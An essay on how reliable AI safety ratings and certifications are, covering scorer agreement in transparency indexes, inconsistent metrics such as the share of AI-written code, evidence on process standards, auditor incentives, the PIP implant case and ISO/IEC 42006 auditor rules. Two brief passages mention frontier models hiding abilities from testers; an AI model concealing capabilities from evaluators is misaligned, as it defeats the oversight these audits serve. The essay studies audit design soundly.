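The closest test in AI comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score what AI companies disclose. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it has disclosed the computing power used in its final training run. Two researchers score every indicator independently and then resolve their disagreements.

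| Edition | Companies | Scores compared | Disagreements | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

The original *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also gives a kappa of 0.67. The raw agreement is almost the same as that of the two assessors at the hiring company, whose kappa was only 0.24. The kappas differ because the AI companies earned an average of 37 points out of 100, so the scorers had a substantial mix of passes and failures to sort. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports only the raw agreement for its own scores. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), kappa can be estimated at roughly 0.78 by assuming that both scorers awarded points at about the final average rate of 41%,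 which would make chance agreement about 52%.

The agreement is good, but the task is fairly easy. A scorer has to decide whether a company has published its risk thresholds, which is much simpler than deciding whether the thresholds are low enough. The two scorers also belonged to the same team and worked from the same information.

Graders of safety frameworks have a harder question to answer, and they have published much less about how well they agree. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more concrete indicators, but doesn't apply them to any company. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four areas, and another did so for the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores,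 and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

A review of this kind catches mistakes but doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewers knew the first scores when they formed their opinions. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so anyone could grade the same passages without looking at the scores and then calculate kappa.

Outsiders cannot check how closely the assessors agreed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. Seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

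Small differences of opinion can change the published result. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28 when a C+ requires 2.3. If one of three experts grading an area had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C, that grade would have been 0.7 points higher. Averaged over three experts and six areas, this would have raised its overall score by 0.7 / (3 × 6) ≈ 0.04, enough for a C+. The panel also had a new member and the index had two new indicators, so the lower grade is weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

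SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta overall. SaferAI says such differences arise because it graded only what the frameworks promise, while other assessors also count safety research and test reports. This difference in scope explains much of the gap, but the institute's experts also put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C−) when they graded safety frameworks separately, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence.

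The two groups may not really disagree, because the companies updated their frameworks between the assessments and small scoring changes could reverse a lead of one percentage point. SaferAI weights its 65 criteria unequally, but if they all counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes could reverse the order. Both groups rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, and that result is more reliable.

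Assessors agree more on how companies rank than on the level of the grades. SaferAI, which measured Anthropic's framework against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave it 34%, while the institute's experts gave it a B−. A reader who saw only the 34% would form a very different impression of the company from one who saw only the B−.

### When companies count different things

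Suppose a developer releases 20 model versions to the public in a year and tests 19 of them beforehand. It reports that it tested 95% of its releases. It also runs 60 versions internally, of which it tested six. For all versions together, the figure is

(19 + 6) / (20 + 60) ≈ 31%.

A competitor also has 80 versions, counts all of them and tests 48, so it reports 60%. It looks far more careless than the first developer, although it tested almost twice as many versions. Neither company has lied, and two auditors who checked the figures against the records would agree on both.

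A certificate's scope can mislead in the same way, and so can the freedom to tailor a standard. The hiring company's procedure treats ranking a new group of applicants as a significant change that needs an impact assessment. A rival whose procedure treats only a new model as significant can start ranking warehouse workers without an assessment and have no deviation to report.

Assessors also adjust their ratings to the circumstances. Simon and colleagues compare a help desk for 2,000 users around the world with one for 20 people in the same building. The first needs dedicated staff and formal procedures, while the second can manage with a project leader who logs requests and meets the users regularly. An assessor who demanded more of the smaller one would waste the company's time. The adjustment is sensible, but it means two companies at level 3 may work in very different ways. A buyer that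 plans to use a small supplier's model worldwide needs to know which circumstances the assessors had in mind.

Secrecy also biases ratings in a way that is hard to correct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It doesn't try to rate how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers. Some of those companies are probably more open, but others may just have spent more time on the forms.

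Scores are also hard to compare over time. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies that had never taken part. Comparing single items is safer. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a real decline in openness.

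Even with identical definitions, many counts in AI development are too small to compare. Suppose two developers each release four major models a year, and each has a 90% chance of finishing every required test before any given release. They are equally reliable, yet there is about a 48% chance that they will report different percentages at the end of the year. If one reports 100% and the other 75%, they differ by only one release. The SPICE assessments had small samples too. *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC 15504 Software Process Capability Scale* (El Emam, 1998) reports a median of only seven process instances per assessment in 30 of them.

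### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

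Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure different things, so their figures do not show that AI does 90% of the programming at Anthropic and 12% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic reports the share of code that AI wrote, while Google DeepMind reports the share of changes in which a person played some part. Suppose a company's engineers make 100 changes of equal length, AI writes 92% of the code in each, and a person guides or corrects the AI in 88 of them. That company would report 92% by Anthropic's measure and 88% by Google DeepMind's.

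Anthropic's engineers also direct and review Claude's work, so the share of Anthropic's changes that involve humans could be as high as Google DeepMind's, but the published figures don't rule out a much lower share. Comparing the companies would require both measures from each, using the same definitions of a change and a human contribution.

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a lower figure in its text, which says Claude accounts for more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026. Infobae reports that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, whereas the second-quarter figure was eight times. Output may have grown more than fivefold in three months, or Anthropic may have counted something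 different, since the code that engineers contribute isn't necessarily the code that the company ships.

In autumn 2025, several articles reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably not true. An auditor with access to the code and an agreed definition of AI-written code could have settled the question in a few days.

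### Making ratings more comparable

Common definitions are the easiest improvement. If a standard defined a release as any version that people outside the development team can use, the developer with 60 internal versions would have to include most of them. Companies should also publish the two counts behind each percentage, since seeing "19 of 20" at least prompts a reader to ask which 20 were counted.

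Written criteria can help with judgements as well as counts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI models graded the seriousness of omissions from clinical notes, a task rather like deciding whether a missing bias report is a minor or a major nonconformity. Without written criteria, the models gave the same grade in 66% of 171 cases, but kappa was only 0.18. With written criteria, another pair of models reached a kappa of 0.66. Because the models changed as well as the instructions, the criteria may not explain all of the improvement, and the result may not apply to human auditors. The criteria also pushed the grades towards "critical", and criteria can make graders agree on a severity that is too high or too low.

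Shared test cases would show whether auditors apply the criteria in the same way. An accreditation body could give 30 auditors the same file of procedures, logs and interview notes from a fictional AI company, ask each for findings and grades, and publish how far they agreed. If half graded an untested release as a minor failing and half as a major one, the standard would need clearer wording or the auditors would need more training. The body could also test whether auditors find the same evidence by hiding the important records among several thousand others and letting each auditor decide what to request.

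An invented company can't reproduce a nervous engineer or a manager who avoids a question, so certification bodies should also have two assessors rate separately in some real audits. In the SPICE method, two assessors record their ratings separately before discussing them and agreeing on a final one. El Emam and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that the agreed rating is more reliable than either individual one, though their study didn't test this. The separate ratings are worth keeping because the agreed rating doesn't show how much the assessors initially differed.

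One doubled audit reveals little, however. With the 50 controls at the hiring company, the approximate standard error of kappa is

√[0.84 × 0.16 / (50 × 0.21²)] ≈ 0.25,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The assessors might be no better than chance or quite good. To reduce the margin to 0.1 either way, a certification body would need roughly 1,150 controls, or about 30 audits that each cover all 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. A large certifier could collect that many in a year or two, and several small ones could pool their results.

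The cost of a second assessment depends on how much of the audit it repeats. In the SPICE trials, collecting evidence took 32% of the effort on average, and producing and checking the ratings took 14%. Sending a second team to gather its own evidence is therefore much more expensive than having a second person rate the first team's file, so a certifier might send a second team for only one audit in 20.

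Better agreement can also save time, and therefore some money. In the Sanofi assessments, El Emam and colleagues found that assessors who disagreed more about organisation-wide processes, such as staff training, took longer to reach a consensus. The researchers found no such relationship for processes within single projects.

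## Whether conforming to a process standard leads to better results

Auditors can agree on every finding even if the practices they certify make no difference to the product. A buyer wants to know whether the hiring company's certificate is evidence that its ranking model is fair. A regulator deciding whether to make certificates compulsory wants to know whether that would make models fairer. A certificate can be evidence that a model is fair even if requiring certificates would not make models fairer.

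Researchers have studied the effects of process standards since the 1990s, mostly in software, manufacturing and pollution control. They have usually found that conforming companies do better, but it is much harder to show that the standard is the reason.

### Selection, treatment and decoupling

Suppose 100 certified developers of hiring software average two serious complaints a year, and 100 uncertified ones average four. Companies that were already careful may have sought certificates because they could pass the audit cheaply. If the certified companies also averaged two complaints before certification, the standard changed nothing, and the whole difference comes from selection. If they averaged four beforehand, while the uncertified companies stayed at four, the standard probably changed how they work, which is called a treatment effect.

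Even if certification only attracts better companies without improving them, buyers can use it to identify those companies. A regulator can't benefit from this selection alone, because once the law requires every company to have a certificate, careless companies will get one too, and buyers will no longer learn much from it.

Companies can also keep the paperwork apart from the work, which researchers call decoupling. Staff write the impact assessments in the week before the audit, and engineers release models as they always did. Say that following the standard really does cut complaints from four to two, but only half of the certified companies follow it. The average for certified companies is then

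0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3,

so a study of certificates would find only half the effect of the standard. A buyer who sees nothing but the certificate should expect the smaller effect. A manager who is deciding whether to follow the standard in earnest should expect the larger one.

Certification can also make a company look worse, if the standard leads it to record complaints it used to miss.

### Maturity levels and software defects

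Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a single IT company that moved up the levels of the Capability Maturity Model while it worked on one large system. In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 of its software products. Because one company made them all, differences between companies in hiring or management can't explain the results. They found that products made at higher levels had better quality. Reduced rework saved more effort than the extra discipline took, and the products took less time and effort overall.

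An earlier version of the analysis, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, put numbers on the savings. A 1% increase in quality, measured by how few defects testers found, went with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. If those ratios hold for large changes, doubling quality would multiply development time by

2^(−0.45) ≈ 0.73

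and effort by 2^(−0.61) ≈ 0.66, a saving of about a quarter and a third respectively. Quality improved with each round of process changes, but by less each time.

Reducing defects helps little if the dangerous ones remain. A Hewlett-Packard programme cut defects about sixfold in nine years, but critical and serious defects fell only 2.5-fold, so severe defects made up a larger share of those left. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) looked for the same pattern in 7,545 defects from 20 years of work on an inventory system, during which the developer rose from level 1 to level 5. They counted a defect as severe if it crashed the program or made an important function fail.

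They found the opposite of Hewlett-Packard's pattern. The table shows the estimated share of severe defects among those that testers found before the customer accepted the software:

| Type of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| With clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

Projects that were simple, small or had unclear requirements gained almost nothing. The effect was stronger for defects that users found after release. On an average project, each extra level was associated with a drop of about 14 percentage points in the share of these defects that were severe, compared with under 3 points for defects found before release. Unclear requirements did not significantly change the post-release benefit.

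The data are unusually good because the developer and its customer checked each other's records of defects and their severity. The study is weaker at separating the effect of the company's level from other changes over time. Over 20 years the company also got better tools and came to know the system well, and Harter and colleagues did not include the calendar year in their model. They did check team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, none of which had a significant effect. The company also slipped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps to separate the effects of level and time, but one brief drop is limited evidence.

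Comparisons across companies include more organisations but rely on weaker data. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of 138 people in 56 organisations that had been assessed. At level 3, 80% rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. But the respondents knew their organisation's level when they answered, and people who have worked for years to reach level 3 have a reason to think it was worth it.

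The largest reported gains are the most suspect. The consultant Capers Jones reported that companies rising from the bottom to the top of his firm's own scale had 90% fewer defects and more than quadrupled their productivity. According to *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999), his firm filled in missing data by asking teams to reconstruct their effort from memory. For companies that didn't count defects, it estimated the number from figures for similar companies that did. McGarry and colleagues studied 15 projects inside one organisation and found no strong evidence of a benefit, although all the relationships were in the expected direction.

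El Emam and Goldenson conclude that higher capability generally goes with better performance, but that none of the studies they reviewed shows that capability causes the better performance. They discount the many success stories from single companies, because companies whose programmes failed are unlikely to report it and companies with poor processes rarely have data to publish. Agrawal and Chari examined 37 projects at level 5, the highest level, in four organisations and found that most factors once thought to drive effort and quality mattered less there. Because their sample included no projects at lower levels, they could not directly measure what level 5 had contributed.

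### Ratings of single processes

A carmaker that relies on capability ratings needs to know whether the rating of a particular process predicts how well projects do. El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, tested this with data from 70 assessments in 44 organisations, part of the SPICE trials. They added up each project's ratings on the attributes of levels 1 to 3 and compared the total with how the assessment's sponsor, or someone the sponsor chose, judged the project on a four-point scale from poor to excellent.

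The table gives some of the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the rating predicted the judgement perfectly, and 0 means it didn't help predict it. Large organisations are those with more than 50 IT staff.

| Sponsor's judgement of the project | Software design, large | Software design, small | Integration and testing, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets its schedule | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| Meets its budget | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
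| Satisfies its requirements | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Satisfies the customer | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Staff productivity | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Staff morale | 0.55 | 0.12 | −0.20 |

A good design process was associated with better results on almost every measure in large organisations, but only with meeting the schedule in small ones. The last column should concern anyone who wants to certify testing, because a highly rated testing process was associated with higher productivity but hardly at all with software that met its requirements or satisfied the customer.

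The study examined 36 correlations, including those for a third process, coding. Eight were both reasonably large (at least 0.3) and statistically significant. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so the ratings do measure something real. But the sponsor who paid for the assessment also judged the project, and one opinion may have influenced the other. Each group had only 14 to 27 projects, and disagreements among the assessors probably weakened the correlations.

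*Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999), a companion study of 56 projects, found that a better process for analysing requirements was associated with higher productivity in large organisations, but with no other measure of performance. El Emam and Birk warn that published results probably overstate the standards' benefits, because people with a stake in process assessment may withhold studies that find no benefit.

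### Certificates for quality, pollution and security

Research on management-system certificates has larger samples and better comparison groups. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with others that had looked equally likely to adopt it but did not. Levine and Toffel estimated that likelihood from company records, including the cost of workplace injuries in the two previous years.

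Levine and Toffel found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. A company may seek a certificate because it expects to win a big contract, and would have grown anyway. The certificate may also bring in customers who require one, so sales can rise without any improvement in the work. The effect on injuries, the outcome closest to safety, was small, though ISO 9001 is not mainly about protecting workers.

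Evidence on pollution is more relevant to AI, because both can harm people who never chose to deal with the company responsible. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, requires a site to set environmental objectives and manage its work to meet them, but sets no limits on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the analysis accounted for each facility's past emissions and violations, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. This is probably the best evidence that a standard without performance limits can reduce harm.

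Certified facilities vary a lot around the average. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared American facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly with those that had implemented it poorly. After certification, the thorough facilities had better environmental performance. Both groups held the same certificate, so a plant's neighbours could not have told from it how thoroughly the plant had implemented the standard.

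Something similar happens in information security. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Corey Angst and colleagues studied data breaches at more than 5,000 American hospitals. Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and hospitals that adopted it for the sake of appearances were more likely to suffer them.

Evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 prevents breaches is weaker than the evidence on ISO 14001 and pollution. Much of the research concerns costs and profits, and breach counts are hard to interpret because a company that improves its monitoring detects more breaches. Insurance claims avoid some of this problem because they reflect actual losses. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a simpler certificate that covers five technical controls, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference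 must be due to selection, because an organisation that seeks certification is probably careful in other ways too.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Probably no one has yet done a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or any other AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and public lists of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, which cover famous companies more than others. No one seems to have tested whether developers with good grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have fewer incidents either, and such a test would show very little because the index includes only nine companies.

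The older research is a reasonable guide for everyday AI products such as the hiring model, because their faults are common enough to count and thousands of companies make or adapt them. In software, however, process maturity did little to reduce the share of severe defects before release when requirements were unclear, and it is hard to define clearly what makes a good applicant. A company that adopts a standard without first settling what its model should do may therefore gain less than the average found in that research.

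For catastrophic risks the evidence helps much less, because researchers can't compare rates of events that hardly ever happen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a study needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

company-years. Suppose a frontier developer has a 2% chance of a severe incident each year, and that following a standard would halve it. Then *n* is about 2,300. If the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 were split into two groups of six, the study would take about 385 years.

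Researchers could compare companies that adopt a standard with companies that don't, but frontier developers tend to adopt such measures at the same time. Under the White House accord, six of them have promised to hire auditors by the same date, which leaves no natural comparison group. Researchers could also track near misses, which are more frequent than disasters, but reports of them depend on how candid staff are, and nobody has shown that preventing minor failures also prevents catastrophic ones.

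Simple before-and-after comparisons are almost useless for AI because its development and use change so quickly. The company that Harter and colleagues studied used one programming language for 20 years, but a frontier developer may replace its training methods several times between two audits, and its customers may start using its models for riskier tasks. Incidents could therefore double in the year after certification even if certification had prevented half of those that would otherwise have occurred.

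A standard can also contain the wrong advice. In 1973 the management scholar Richard Nolan used the budgets of three firms to propose that computing departments develop in stages. El Emam and Goldenson recount that his theory entered the textbooks, and that Nolan and his colleagues turned it into guidance for managers, before other researchers tested it and mostly failed to confirm it. El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, argue that evidence for a practice should ideally come before a standard that requires it. They defend the SPICE trials, which test a draft standard in real assessments before it becomes final, as a second-best approach.

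AI developers agree on some practices well enough to standardise them, such as keeping test data out of training and recording which data went into each model. They don't agree on how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers, so a standard that prescribed one method might spread a bad one. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly avoids this risk by letting each company choose its own controls. A researcher studying the standard's effect would therefore have to record which controls each company chose, as well as whether it is certified.

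### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could start with companies that make high-risk systems for hiring, education and credit, because there are many such companies and their systems' faults can be measured. They would recruit companies that want a certificate but can't easily afford one, and offer to pay for it. A lottery would decide which half is audited this year and which half a year later. Because all the companies would have chosen to seek certification and only chance would decide which went first, selection could not explain a difference between the two groups.

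Inspections can be assigned by lottery, as California's workplace safety agency does for some workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones.

The outcome must not depend on the companies' own records, which certification is likely to change. An outside laboratory could give every hiring model the same set of CVs before the first audits and again a year later, without telling the companies which CVs it would use. Suppose 40% of the models in each group fail at the start. After a year, 25% fail in the certified group and 35% in the waiting group. The estimated effect is

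(40 − 25) − (40 − 35) = 10 percentage points.

The waiting group's 5-point improvement would have happened anyway, perhaps because better base models came out. By the formula above, detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 35% takes about 325 companies in each group, or 650 in all. Customers could report serious incidents for both groups on the same form, though there would probably be too few incidents for more than a rough check.

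To measure decoupling, the researchers would return unannounced some months after each audit and check whether staff had followed the company's procedures on a sample of recent releases. They could then compare companies that follow the standard with those that only hold the certificate. That comparison would be less reliable than the main one because companies would not have been assigned by lottery to follow the standard or not.

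From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers of such systems to have a quality management system, whether or not anyone audits it. A study that started after that date would measure what an outside audit adds to one the law already requires. That may be the more useful result for legislators, who chose to let most of these providers assess themselves.

There are too few frontier developers for such a lottery, but a developer could run one among its own teams. It could require half of them, chosen at random, to have a second engineer review every change to the training code. It could also plant harmless faults in all the teams' work, much as Chan and colleagues propose for testing a company's checks. If ordinary review caught 60% of the planted faults and adding a second reviewer raised that to 80%, about 80 faults in each group would be enough to detect the difference, though the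 company would need more if results varied a lot between teams. The experiment could be over in a few months, before the review methods had changed, and a standards committee could use the result to decide whether to require a second reviewer.

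## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

Even a standard that improves results depends on auditors who look for faults and report the ones they find. But the audited company chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another. An auditor may lose the client by reporting a major nonconformity and may face no consequences for overlooking one.

Suppose the certifier earns €15,000 a year from the hiring company and expects to keep it for six more years. If reporting a serious fault creates a 30% chance that the company will leave at once, honesty costs the certifier

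0.3 × 6 × €15,000 = €27,000

in expected fees. If discovery of its silence would cost it €200,000 in lost business, silence is the cheaper choice as long as the chance of discovery is below 27,000 / 200,000 = 13.5%. Few auditors calculate like this, but they don't have to. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try.

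Auditors' reputations give them a reason to resist pressure from clients, because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, companies usually want a highly reputable auditor. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn of its mistakes, and most of the evidence in an AI audit is confidential. Homewood and colleagues also expect small audit firms to feel more pressure than large ones, because each big client provides a larger share of their income.

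### Changing who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

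Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years:

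- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit, often by recording emissions just below the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from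 the regulator.

Even a modest rate of checking is hard to evade repeatedly. If 20% of visits have their readings repeated, an auditor who invents the readings for 15 visits has a 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% chance of escaping any check. For the hiring company's certifier, a 20% chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of staying silent to €40,000, above the €27,000 cost of being honest.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees alone, for instance, would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra for a good report. Changing only who pays may therefore not be enough to fix AI auditing.

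Two features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in AI. First, the checkers could measure the same chimney with the same technology a few days later. Another AI auditor could rerun a bias test on a stored model, but if she disagreed with the first auditor about whether a threat model was adequate, neither would necessarily be dishonest. Honest assessors often gave different ratings in the SPICE trials. Second, the Gujarat regulator could respond to a truthful report by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, whereas nobody can penalise a developer under the White House accord if its auditor reports a failure.

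### Eight audits of a breast implant factory

Auditors can also miss a fault without being dishonest. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. In about 2000 its managers began filling some of them with industrial silicone, which was much cheaper than the medical gel the rules required. EU law required PIP to have a notified body inspect its quality system and design documents and keep it under surveillance, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to do this.

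TÜV assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved the company every time, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. It announced every visit in advance and never examined an implant or the company's business records. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after receiving information about possible problems in 2009. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV instead.

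The courts disagreed for a decade about what TÜV should have done:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV met its obligations |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to inspect implants or records, but a duty of diligence |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | TÜV is not liable to the claimant |
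| 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Annuls the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV is liable, but the court rejects many of the claims |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms TÜV's liability |

In the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008, the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains, a notified body with evidence of a possible fault must take all the steps needed to fulfil its duty of diligence. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether patients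 can claim damages from them. Schmitt lost in Germany because the judges saw no proof that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before her operation.

The French Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence looked more closely at what TÜV could have noticed. It found that checking the records would have exposed an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. If each implant takes 300 grams of gel, for example, one tonne can't fill 10,000 of them. The court thought the mismatch would have called for unannounced visits, which would have revealed the fraud.

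The check may have been harder than that suggests. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look right. If so, the auditors might have needed the supplier's own sales figures.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) took up the case that the Cour de cassation had sent back in 2018. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021), TÜV's lawyer objected that the Paris ruling contradicted both the EU judgment and a decision by the Versailles appeal court that January. The Cour de cassation (2023) then stated the duty more precisely. If there are signs that a device doesn't comply, the notified body must check the devices or the records of raw materials purchased, or visit unannounced. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that this settled the question of TÜV's liability in France.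 TÜV Rheinland stressed in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) how much the earlier appeal decisions had differed.

One notorious case shows what an auditor can miss by looking only at what the company has prepared for her, but not how often audits fail, since nobody counts the frauds that audits deter. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that certification isn't designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules. An auditor of an AI developer can do better by comparing records that a dishonest company would find hard to falsify consistently. If the developer rented enough computing power for five large training runs but logged only three, she should ask about the difference.

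The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. The AI Act doesn't require its notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

### Who checks the certifier

A certifier hired by a company must follow several layers of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, treats payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. It allows such payment but requires the certifier to identify and address threats of this kind. Whoever decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. A certifier that has carried out internal audits for a company must wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited.

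ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier may not advise the client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if they are called inspections. It may teach a public course on AI management, but only using generic, publicly available information.

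The standard also sets minimum qualifications. Every auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

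A lead auditor must also have trained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed when the standard came out, so experience of ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

These requirements are reasonable for checking whether the hiring company followed its own procedures. But a year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging whether a bias test was any good, and even less for judging whether a frontier model was hiding an ability. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed, but each certifier decides how deep that knowledge must be.

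ISO/IEC also requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company arranges access. This rule is sound, but a certifier who applies it goes without the fee until the company provides access.

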